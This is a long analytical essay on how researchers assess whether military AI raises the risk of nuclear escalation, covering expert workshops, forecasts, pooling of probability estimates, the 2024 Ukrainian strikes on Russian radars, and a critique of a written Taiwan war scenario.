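# The evidence on AI and nuclear escalation: expert judgement, scenarios, human wargames and history

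## What is claimed about AI and nuclear escalation, and why it cannot be observed directly

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their arsenals. They are also investing in artificial intelligence (AI) for their armed forces, mostly to speed up decisions and to let weapons and sensors work with less human control. Researchers and officials have argued for years about the combined effect of these developments. Their most common worry is that AI could push a crisis between nuclear-armed states towards nuclear war, though some think that particular uses of AI would make such a war less likely. Neither side can point to a real case, so both rely on indirect evidence: expert opinion, written scenarios, games with human players, experiments and the history of earlier crises.

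### Four routes to nuclear use

Escalation is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, and nuclear escalation is a rise that ends in the use of nuclear weapons. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation monograph, adds that a rise counts as escalation only if at least one side thinks it crosses a line that matters. Two sides can draw those lines in different places. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target only because they suited the job. Nobody had fired cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serb leaders saw the strike as a major escalation.

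In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer separate three routes to escalation by what the escalating state intended. In deliberate escalation, a government means to escalate. It may strike first because it expects a nuclear attack, or use a nuclear weapon to stop a conventional war it is losing. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts on purpose but does not intend the act's effect on the other side. The Tomahawks are a small example; the nuclear version would be a conventional strike that happens to damage the rival's nuclear forces. Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised act.

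Catalytic escalation is a fourth route, in which a third party, or an act whose author is unclear, sets two states against each other. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. No such war occurred, and many thought the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021) revived it in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, arguing that a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to provoke a nuclear war.

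Johnson gives a harmless example in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. In 2016 a website published an invented story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Johnson also imagines a worse case, in which a cyber operation hits both rivals and convinces each that the other did it.

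*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, separates accidental or unauthorised nuclear use from use that results from a leader's decision. This coarser division is useful for assessing evidence because engineers can test much of the equipment, software and procedures that accidents depend on, whereas leaders' decisions depend on what a few people believe under stress. McDonnell and colleagues also assume that the likeliest path to nuclear use runs through a major conventional war, in which case most of the risk depends on those leaders' decisions.

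### Where AI could enter

Automation has been used longest in early warning, the satellites and radars that detect an attack and the software that merges their data. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which also carries launch orders. From the late 1950s, an American computer network called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment combined radar tracks of approaching bombers and directed interceptors towards them. Machine learning could detect a real attack sooner, but it could also report one that is not happening, because such systems fail in odd ways on data unlike their training data and because an adversary can feed them false inputs.

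Decision-support systems are software that gives human decision makers assessments, predictions or recommendations. They can affect a nuclear crisis without being connected to a nuclear weapon, because they can shape what a leader thinks is happening. SIPRI points out that the wording and layout of an output can nudge a reader towards an escalatory conclusion even when the software recommends nothing. SIPRI also doubts that prediction carries over from physics to politics. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land, but that does not mean it can judge whether the other government is bluffing, which is usually the more important question in a nuclear crisis.

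AI can also affect nuclear risk through autonomous conventional forces, such as drones, uncrewed submarines and precision weapons that find and hit targets with little human control. Nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles with either kind of warhead. An attack on shared equipment can look like the start of an attack on the nuclear force. Better surveillance and targeting could also threaten the mobile missiles and submarines that a state relies on for retaliation, and a state that fears losing them has a reason to use them early. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to survive such threats in the near term, but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, are more vulnerable.

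Few specialists expect automated launch, the form of AI escalation familiar from films. Russia has a retaliatory system called Perimetr that reportedly allows some automated operation, and in 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed an AI-based counterpart. But Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), a report on SIPRI's latest yearbook, says AI's present role in nuclear command is probably limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring. Outsiders cannot verify either point, but governments have their own reasons not to give up the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government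 is likely to let a machine decide to launch, and that the danger lies in how AI affects the humans who decide.

Four effects recur in the literature on those humans.

One claim is that AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, because automated systems act or advise faster than people can deliberate. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argue that leaders short of time fall back on mental shortcuts and misread the other side more often. Yet McDonnell and colleagues list shorter decision time among the risks of AI and longer decision time among its benefits. Both can be true, because software that detects a launch sooner gives a president more minutes to decide, while software that speeds up the opponent's attack leaves fewer. A claim about AI and decision time is therefore of little use unless it specifies the software and who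 has it.

The next concern is false signals, such as warnings of missiles that don't exist, information made up by a language model, or a forged video of generals planning a first strike. Another is overtrust, which includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. This bias gets worse when the operator cannot see how the machine reached its answer. Zatsepina (2026) lists opacity, speed and algorithmic bias as three things that AI adds to nuclear decisions, and argues that together they undermine a theory of deterrence that assumes cautious and rational leaders. The last concern is unclear attribution, the difficulty of finding out who carried out a cyberattack or sent a drone.

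Each of these has a hopeful counterpart. Trinkunas and Lin, who are mostly pessimistic, accept that AI could reduce misperception by helping leaders tell real signals from noise. Nobody has settled by argument alone which tendency is stronger.

### Why nobody can simply look

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, use the term "0-n problem" for the basic difficulty that there are no nuclear wars between states to observe. The United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan in August 1945, but no other country had any then, so the only war with nuclear use does not show how two nuclear powers behave in a crisis.

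The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949 is only limited evidence about the yearly risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since then, the probability of avoiding one for all 77 years would be 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46 per cent. With a yearly chance of 3.8 per cent, it would still be about 5 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against very high yearly risks, but it cannot distinguish a small risk from a moderate one, let alone show whether AI has changed the risk in the last few years.

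There is no publicly documented nuclear crisis in which AI shaped the decision. Governments may know of one and keep it secret. McDonnell and colleagues searched open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin for nuclear uses of AI and found very little authoritative writing on China's plans. Even a documented case of a leader making a disastrous decision with an AI adviser would not show whether the AI was responsible, because nobody can rerun the crisis to see what the same leader would have done without it.

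Related cases provide only a little evidence. Wars that began without any leader's authorisation would be the natural comparison for accidental escalation, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) notes that history offers few of them. A possible example of overtrust in AI is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of human targets in Gaza. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) relays testimony from six unnamed intelligence officers that officers spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The testimony remains largely unverified. If it is accurate, it is evidence that human review can become a formality in wartime, but it has no bearing on how a government treats a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

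Trinkunas and Lin observe that developers who want to train an AI system on nuclear crises also have almost no real ones to use, and may have to generate data from simulations and wargames. Such a system's advice in a crisis would then rest partly on the same games that researchers use to study crises. Rautenbach writes of the field, "Much of what we ‘know’ rests on theory and historical analogy."

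### The drone and the radar

A single example makes the difficulty easier to handle. State A and State B both have nuclear weapons and are in a crisis. An autonomous drone of unknown ownership strikes one of State A's early-warning radars. The route from there to nuclear use has five links:

1. The crisis: A and B are already in a confrontation in which each fears an attack.
2. The incident: the drone hits the radar.
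3. Blame: A's leaders conclude that B sent the drone.
4. Response before attribution: A takes military action against B while its investigators are still at work.
5. Nuclear use: A or B uses a nuclear weapon in the fighting that follows.

If any link fails, this route to nuclear war closes, so the whole route is less probable than its weakest link.

The wreckage is consistent with all four kinds of escalation. B may have blinded the radar to prepare a first strike, which would be deliberate escalation. B may have wanted only to stop the radar from tracking its conventional missiles, which would be inadvertent. The drone may have malfunctioned and flown to the wrong target, or a third party may have sent it. A's leaders have to decide how to respond without knowing which explanation is true, and they would need to respond fastest if B were preparing a first strike.

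AI can affect several steps in this chain of events at once. An autonomous drone can complete its mission without a radio link to an operator, which leaves investigators with one fewer trail to follow. A decision-support system in A's capital might identify B as the likely sender with more confidence than the evidence justifies. The loss of the radar leaves A with poorer warning of the next attack, whoever launches it. Wan (2026) argues in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* that governments have not thought hard enough about such dangers, in which non-nuclear weapons affect nuclear systems.

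Something close to the first half of this story has happened. On 22 May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked an early-warning radar site at Armavir in southern Russia, and later that month others attacked a second site at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from territory that Ukraine controlled. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) describes satellite images showing damage to at least one radar at Armavir. These radars are part of the system that would warn Moscow of an American missile attack. A Ukrainian intelligence source said that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces. But the physicist and nuclear analyst James Acton calculated that Armavir covered only a small part of the war zone and that Orsk was of no use to Russia in the war.

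Some of the blame did fall on the other nuclear power, the United States. Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister of Russia, speculated that the United States had known of the attacks or even directed them. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused it of failing to prevent them and warned of an "asymmetrical response". The United States had complained to Ukraine about the attacks.

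Two weeks after the first strike, Acton (2024) wrote in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, a commentary on Ukraine's use of American weapons, that Russia did not appear to have responded. Russian doctrine allowed for nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command systems, and the first Trump administration had made a similar threat about American radars. Acton still judged nuclear use unlikely because it would have been vastly disproportionate, and expected any Russian response to be louder threats or a higher alert level. In November 2024, Russia approved a revised doctrine that names drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

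The parallel is only partial, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and everyone soon knew that the drones were Ukrainian. The open question was who had given the orders. It is also unclear how much AI the drones used. SIPRI lists strikes on early-warning radar among Ukraine's uses of AI-enabled drones, but Liang and Acton do not mention AI. The episode makes it plausible that someone would attack such a radar and that people would suspect a nuclear rival. It is only one case of what might happen after that, and in this case the worst did not follow. It does not show what AI would have changed.

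### Stating a claim that evidence can touch

The claim that "AI raises the risk of nuclear war" is too vague to test. A testable claim must specify an outcome, a mechanism, the people who decide and a comparison with the same crisis without AI. In the radar example, a drone of unknown ownership destroys an early-warning radar. One claim that a study could disprove is that senior officials who get an AI system's assessment of who sent the drone more often order a strike on the rival before the sender is established than officials who get the same evidence from human analysts and have the same time to decide.

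The outcome in that sentence is a conventional strike. Writers on this subject easily move from "more aggressive" to "closer to nuclear war", skipping a step or two in between. Acton's list of likely Russian reactions shows how many responses lie between doing nothing and using nuclear weapons. A finding of more threats or higher alert levels therefore needs separate evidence before it can support a claim about nuclear use.

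Different mechanisms call for different tests. The claim above is about overtrust, so it holds decision time constant. A test of whether AI causes harm through speed should keep the adviser the same and vary the number of minutes officials have to decide. To study false warnings of missile attack, researchers should probably start with the warning software's error rate and study the officials later.

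Nuclear states differ in who can order a strike and how quickly they can launch one. In France, Russia and the United States, a single leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. Russia and the United States keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, on warning of an attack, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A finding about a president who has ten minutes to decide alone does not necessarily apply to a committee in a state that stores its warheads separately.

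Writers most often leave out the comparison with a crisis without AI, which is harder to make than it looks. Such a crisis would still involve computers, radars, tired staff officers and the false alarms that earlier systems produced without machine learning. Writers also have to specify which AI they are removing. Removing the software from A's situation room leaves the drone in place, while removing the drone's autonomy may mean that the attack never happens, or that a saboteur carries it out and investigators identify the culprit by evening. SIPRI asks whether AI introduces new risks, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of escalation altogether, and nobody can tell these three answers apart without a stated comparison.

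### What each kind of evidence observes

In September 2025 SIPRI brought diplomats and experts to Stockholm, including people from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, and took them through three scenarios about military AI and nuclear escalation. Researchers can learn a great deal from such a meeting about what informed people believe will happen and why. Other methods provide different kinds of evidence, but no method lets researchers observe a nuclear decision made with AI.

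| Kind of evidence | What researchers observe | What they could learn about the drone and the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation: workshops, surveys, forecasts | Beliefs | Whether specialists expect State A to blame State B, and how sure they are |
| Written scenarios | Imagined sequences | Whether the five links fit together, and what each one requires |
| Tabletop exercises and wargames | Play | What people in the role of A's leaders do about the strike, and the reasons they give |
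| Experimental wargames and survey experiments | Differences between randomly assigned groups | Whether an AI assessment makes players or respondents hit back sooner |
| Crisis history and near misses | Past events | How real leaders handled doubtful warnings and unclear attacks, nearly always without AI |

Games in which AI models play leaders should be considered separately from games with human players. Panda and Reddie argue that the AI games produce data about the models but not about human decisions, which makes them relevant to the advice a leader might receive but a poor guide to what the leader would do with it.

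Each row of the table can be judged on internal and external validity. Internal validity is the degree to which a difference found in a study is caused by the factor under study. If the players with an AI adviser also had less time than the others, the study cannot separate the adviser's effect from that of time pressure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for real leaders in real crises. Increasing internal validity tends to reduce external validity. Experimental wargames, as Rautenbach describes them, are simplified so that one factor, such as the presence of an AI adviser, can vary over dozens or hundreds of plays, but each simplification makes the game less like a real situation room.

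Careful design can give a wargame internal validity, but researchers always have to argue for its external validity, that is, that its results apply to real crises. Rautenbach holds that games reflect real behaviour better than surveys do, because players compete and their choices have consequences. Panda and Reddie make much the same claim, qualified with "arguably". The view is sensible, but the only direct check would be to compare a game with a nuclear crisis in which AI advised the leaders, and there is no such crisis to use. Researchers can instead compare their players' behaviour with what happened in conventional crises or in nuclear crises from before AI, and then argue step by step that the resemblance is close enough.

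## Using expert workshops, surveys and forecasts

Asking specialists is the quickest way to get evidence about a war that has never happened. Expert elicitation collects their judgements, in words or as probabilities, by a set procedure. The result can depend on which experts the researchers choose, how they frame the questions, whether the experts talk first or answer in private, and how the answers are pooled and reported.

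### From the guest list to the answers

Suppose a research team wants to know how likely nuclear use is after the drone strike on State A's radar. The team has to bring together people who each know part of the problem, such as engineers who build warning software, former officials who have worked in real crises and scholars of the two states' military doctrines. The result can depend heavily on who is invited and who accepts.

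A forecasting question has to name an outcome, a deadline and a way of deciding later who was right. Its wording can affect the answers, both because a vivid scenario can make an event seem likelier and because the rule for deciding the outcome can change what is being forecast. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports estimates, by forecasters with strong records on the prediction website Metaculus, of whether the United States and China would build neural networks into their NC3 by 2028. The question counted only cases that credible public reports had confirmed by 2038. The median answers were 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Read as forecasts of adoption, these figures would suggest that the United States was the likelier adopter, but the forecasters thought China was. One forecaster's estimates show how this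 can happen. They put adoption at 60 per cent for the United States and 70 per cent for China, but the chance that the public would find out at 35 and 15 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 21 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China.

In an open workshop, people discuss the question and the organisers write a summary. Participants hear arguments they had missed, but a senior or confident speaker can sway the others. The Delphi method is designed to let experts share arguments without this pressure. Experts answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone the spread of answers with the reasons for them, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Their answers tend to converge, but convergence alone doesn't show whether they were persuaded or merely drifted towards the middle.

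Other methods test whose judgement deserves more weight. In performance weighting, best known through Cooke's method, experts also answer questions whose answers the researchers already know, and those who score well count for more. In forecasting tournaments, participants answer many questions about events in the near future and are scored once the outcomes are known. The Good Judgment Project did very well in tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and its most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. Both approaches assume that people who do well on questions that can be checked will also do well on the one that can't. But someone who is good at predicting elections or missile tests may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a president will believe a warning.

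### Five estimates and three answers

Suppose five experts give these probabilities of nuclear use after the radar strike: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 per cent. Their mean is 5.3 per cent and their median is 1 per cent. A third way to combine them is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the fifth root of the product of the five odds. The result is 0.0146, or a probability of 1.4 per cent. The headline figure could therefore be 1 per cent or more than 5 per cent, depending on how the same five answers are combined.

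The rules also react differently when the panel changes:

| Pooling rule | All five experts | Without the expert who said 20% | If the lowest estimate were 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3% | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Median | 1% | 0.75% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate, but it is still the right figure for a reader who thinks that one of the five estimates is correct and has no idea which. The geometric mean treats disagreements as ratios, so one tiny estimate can lower it sharply. The median is stable because it ignores how far out the extremes lie, but this means it discards the 20 per cent estimate, which a cautious government might care about most. No single rule suits every purpose, and a study should report the individual estimates along with any pooled one.

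Such figures do reach leaders. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022. The assessment put the chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. A president given only that figure cannot tell whether every analyst said 50 per cent or half said 10 and half said 90.

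### The RAND workshops of 2017

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) is an early and much simpler example of elicitation on AI and nuclear war. This RAND paper is based on three workshops held in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, attended the first, in Santa Monica. They were asked to work out which uses of AI would interest the nuclear states in each of four imagined futures: a Russia with a large nuclear advantage, a China at parity with the other two powers, a successful Pakistani use of tactical nuclear weapons against an Indian invasion, and a collapsing North Korea that attacks its neighbours.

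The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants. Seven identified their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. In small groups, they considered whether AI could find an enemy's missile launchers, whether it should advise leaders in a nuclear crisis, and what AI regulators could learn from arms control. Some wanted only humans to advise leaders, while others thought that unrealistic. At the third workshop, in Arlington, 15 people, including officials from the US Army, the Defense Department and the State Department, discussed what to do about the problems the earlier groups had raised.

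Geist and Lohn sorted the differing views into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might manage some of those tasks, or merely seem to, and wanted it kept out of nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" focused on an adversary's ability to trick the AI, which could make a crisis either safer or more dangerous. These labels are useful, but Geist and Lohn do not report how many people belonged to each camp. They also often write that participants "seemed to agree", so readers cannot tell whether one person disagreed or many did.

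The paper reports that, overall, participants agreed that AI had significant potential to undermine deterrence by 2040. They expected the greatest danger just after AI made a new capability possible, while people were still learning its limits. The paper also describes how things could go well, for example if a reliable AI adviser reduced human error, and says that nobody could yet predict which outcome would occur.

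Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI system might play parts of military wargames better than any human, and they cited work on the computer game StarCraft as a step towards this. An AI program reached the top rank of StarCraft players in 2019. The workshops also predate the language models that officials would now be likely to consult. The workshops are good evidence of what informed Americans worried about in 2017, and several of those worries have lasted, but the date of 2040 is no longer useful as a forecast.

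### Workshops since then

Later organisers have drawn on a wider range of nationalities. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, published in 2020, used regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and another in New York. In September 2025 the institute held a meeting in Stockholm on whether the risks from military AI are new, which is also the central question of Chernavskikh and Palayer's paper. SIPRI wanted a more detailed picture of the risks and ideas for reducing them, and its account of the meeting includes no tally of opinions. SIPRI staff also drew on dialogues the institute had convened when they briefed officials on the dangers that Wan describes.

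The Carnegie Endowment took a more structured approach in 2024, though it studied nuclear escalation in general and did not vary the role of AI. It held one-day workshops on escalation between the United States and each of North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people took part in all, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. They read one-page scenarios set in 2029, in which 25 people had died, and estimated the chance of moving up each step of an escalation ladder: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use and finally a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants discussed how each step might happen but kept their estimates private.

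The estimates varied widely. In one China scenario, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 1 followed by twenty zeros. This is partly because the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance arrives at an overall probability of one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent arrives at one in ten billion. The same applies to the steps from the radar strike to nuclear use, so moderate disagreements about each step become enormous disagreements about the final probability. The Carnegie researchers accept that their smallest estimates probably all mean "practically impossible". They also regret using a different pair of countries at each workshop, which prevented direct comparison, and report that some participants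 struggled with conditional probabilities.

### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gathered a larger sample with the Open Nuclear Network. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report two surveys from that year. They emailed 514 specialists, advertised through professional networks and asked candidates to suggest two people who would agree with them and two who would not. Experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The first survey was completed by 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. Participants spent a median of nine hours on the two surveys together.

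The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave a median estimate of 10 per cent.

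The gap between experts and superforecasters is wider on a question closer to the usual fears about AI, the chance that a state would detonate a nuclear weapon before 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The median expert put this at 1.3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.1 per cent. The survey calls such a detonation inadvertent, though a false alarm normally counts as a cause of accidental escalation.

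Perhaps the experts know things that the superforecasters do not, or perhaps people who expect nuclear war are more likely to make a career of studying it. Debate does not seem to resolve the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. At the Carnegie workshops, by contrast, expertise had no relationship with the estimates, but the group was so small and its answers so scattered that a relationship could easily have gone undetected.

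### Does any forecast isolate AI?

Williams and colleagues asked participants to imagine that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly developed a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and agreed a moratorium on its high-risk uses in these systems. Participants were to estimate only the effect of the policy itself, ignoring what such an agreement would reveal about relations between the five. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. About a fifth of the experts thought it would make no difference, and none thought it would increase the risk.

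The answers do not show that experts attribute a fifth of the risk of nuclear war to AI. The policy leaves out the other four nuclear states, autonomous conventional weapons and any decision-support system outside NC3. Some of its benefit could come from cooperation among the five governments, which might help even if the AI were harmless. A moratorium on high-risk uses would also leave in place AI that might make nuclear war less likely, such as better warning software.

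A 20 per cent cut in a 5 per cent risk would be one percentage point, but the median expert's reduction was half a point. These figures can differ because the expert in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other.

To isolate the effect of AI, a survey would have to ask each person how likely nuclear use is in a stated crisis, both with and without a specified AI system. The difference between the two answers would still measure only that person's belief about the effect.

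### What agreement is worth

Reports often say experts agree that AI raises nuclear risk. The strength of that evidence depends on how the experts came to agree.

Experts who agree may have learned their view from the same places. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 20 of them reduces the error no more than averaging two experts whose errors are independent, and adding another hundred would barely help. Nobody has measured this correlation for nuclear experts, but the community is small. Graham Stacey and Tong Zhao gave interviews that helped Williams and colleagues design their survey, and both are on the Carnegie Endowment's list of participants, as is Andreas Persbo, a co-author of the survey. Publications and workshops also build on each other. SIPRI's June 2025 paper relies repeatedly on the institute's 2020 report, which rested partly on workshops,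 and a new workshop then took up the paper's central question. This is a normal way to develop a line of research, but a reader who finds the same worry in the report, the paper and the new workshop has not found three independent confirmations.

Selection can produce agreement as well. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 specialists, 200 are seriously worried about AI and nuclear weapons. If half of them accept an invitation to a workshop on the subject but only a tenth of the others do, 100 of the 180 participants will be worried. That is 56 per cent of the workshop, compared with 20 per cent of the field. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2017 that their participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields, so the Complacent view may have been underrepresented. Williams and colleagues sensibly asked for nominees who would disagree, but this cannot reach people who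 find the subject too far-fetched to fill in a long survey.

The lack of feedback is harder to fix. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 per cent of the events they call 10 per cent likely happen. Weather forecasters can check this every day, but forecasters of nuclear war have almost nothing to check, and a decade without an attack gives them little evidence of their accuracy. In 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 specialists about the chance of a nuclear attack in the next ten years, and the median answer was 20 per cent. No attack occurred in that time. Someone who had said 20 per cent had given that outcome a probability of 0.80, and someone who had said 1 per cent had given it 0.99. A reader who trusted the two equally in 2005 should therefore have favoured the second by only about 55 to 45 ten years later.

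Superforecasters have track records, but mostly on questions that resolve within one to six months. Williams and colleagues tried a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the median expert's forecast. Some evidence suggests that people who do this well are also good at ordinary geopolitical forecasting. On nuclear war, however, the method mainly tests how well people know their colleagues' views. Among the experts, the third who were worst at predicting the group's view of nuclear catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25 per cent, against 2 per cent for the third who were best. The pessimists misjudged their colleagues' views, but their own forecasts could still be right. The surveys' questions about intermediate events, which will resolve in 2026 and 2030, should provide a better test.

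### Mechanisms instead of rates

People who run workshops can reasonably reply that most of this criticism doesn't apply to them, because they are looking for mechanisms and leave estimating rates to others. A small, unrepresentative group can find a mechanism if just one member knows about it. At RAND's second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target its enemy's launchers. Another group, which included a leading expert on neural networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, disagreed. It thought most machine learning is inherently easy to deceive, so states could keep their launchers hidden. Counting how many participants held each view would not have made the exchange more useful. Inviting worried people may even help a workshop find mechanisms, because they have probably spent the most time looking for ways things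 could go wrong.

Others can then check the mechanism by other means. Geist and Lohn compared the fear about launchers with a RAND model of the hunt for them. Even if an attacker knows exactly where a mobile launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. In the model, an attacker would need three large submarine-launched warheads, each with a ten-minute flight, to cover a single launcher, but only one or two nuclear warheads if it used cruise missiles fired from nearby. The threat therefore depends on where the attacker bases its weapons as well as on how good its AI is, and an arms-control agreement could limit where those weapons are based.

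But the reply applies only to reports that stop at describing mechanisms. The phrase "significant potential to undermine deterrence by 2040" includes both a magnitude and a date, and a workshop that produces no estimates cannot support either. A long list of mechanisms does not imply a high risk, since ten routes with a chance of one in a million each add up to far less risk than one route with a chance of one in a hundred. Participants in a meeting about escalation also naturally spend more time on how crises get worse than on how they end.

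Experts may not agree on the mechanisms either. In discussion, the Carnegie Endowment's participants stressed how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis, but they were much more confident in their private estimates. On average, each attributed 70 to 75 per cent of the chance of all-out nuclear war to just one of the 16 possible paths up the escalation ladder. Yet in each scenario, the participants favoured at least five different paths between them. In one North Korean scenario, one participant was almost certain that any all-out war would come directly from the opening crisis, while another was certain that it would come only after every intermediate step.

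## Judging written scenarios

Participants in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops disagreed about which path a crisis would take to all-out nuclear war. A scenario writer picks one path and follows it to the end, often with dates, clock times and named weapons. Such stories can influence policy. According to *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024), American think-tanks used the novel *Ghost Fleet* to argue for speeding up President Obama's "pivot" to Asia, and Britain's defence ministry used fiction while drafting a national strategy.

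### How a writer builds one

Johnson lists assumptions about the future world, states a hypothesis, and then tells a story in which it comes true. He wants the story to use technology that exists or is in development, and its events to follow from a theory of why states act as they do. He writes that the purpose is to "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" the assumptions behind a theory.

The theory here is the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s. If two states can each destroy the other even after being attacked, neither is likely to start an all-out war, but both may then feel safer starting small ones. On the usual reading, the fear of nuclear war keeps those wars small. Johnson thinks this restraint is an illusion, and he wrote two scenarios about Taiwan to show how it could fail.

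### The "flash war" of 2030

In the first scenario, Johnson assumes that tension over Taiwan grows and that China and the United States each see the other's defensive moves as threats. He also assumes that China's nuclear forces expand until Washington accepts that it is vulnerable to them, and that both countries put AI into their NC3. He hypothesizes that this AI makes unintended nuclear use more likely. The war then lasts less than two hours.

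| Time | What happens | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up | China's nuclear arsenal grows rapidly | Evidence: a 2023 Pentagon report expected more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 |
| Build-up | Both governments rush AI decision-support systems into service | Mostly assumption, with some evidence that China is applying AI to its command systems |
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese sea drone and sinks it | Assumption |
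| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations overwhelm Beijing | Evidence from Ukraine that such tools exist; assumption about their effect |
| 07:15–07:25 | Chinese mobile nuclear launchers move, the American system recommends a show of force, and the White House sends an autonomous bomber | Assumption |
| 07:35–07:50 | The Chinese system warns of an American attack and advises a conventional first strike, and military leaders agree | Assumption, with general research on how automation affects people in combat |
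| 07:55 | The American system recommends a limited nuclear strike | Assumption |
| Afterwards | Both sides use nuclear weapons, millions die, and the two governments agree to stop | Assumption |

Nearly all of Johnson's footnotes are in the build-up, and he gives no source for any step between the collision and the nuclear exchange. The first footnote after the collision comes at the end of the war, where he accepts that human commanders might have bought time and prevented the war. A reader who checks the early footnotes and finds real documents could easily trust the later events more than they deserve.

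Even the build-up in Johnson's story has weak points. He quotes the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy as promising "advanced [including AI-enhanced] decision support", but he added the words in brackets. His evidence on China is more direct. He cites open sources indicating that it is using AI to prepare for warfare at every level, including nuclear, and to improve command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. But Wehsener and colleagues' forecasters thought it unlikely that either country would publicly confirm by 2028 that its NC3 included neural networks. Johnson's story depends on both countries having neural networks that advise leaders on when to attack.

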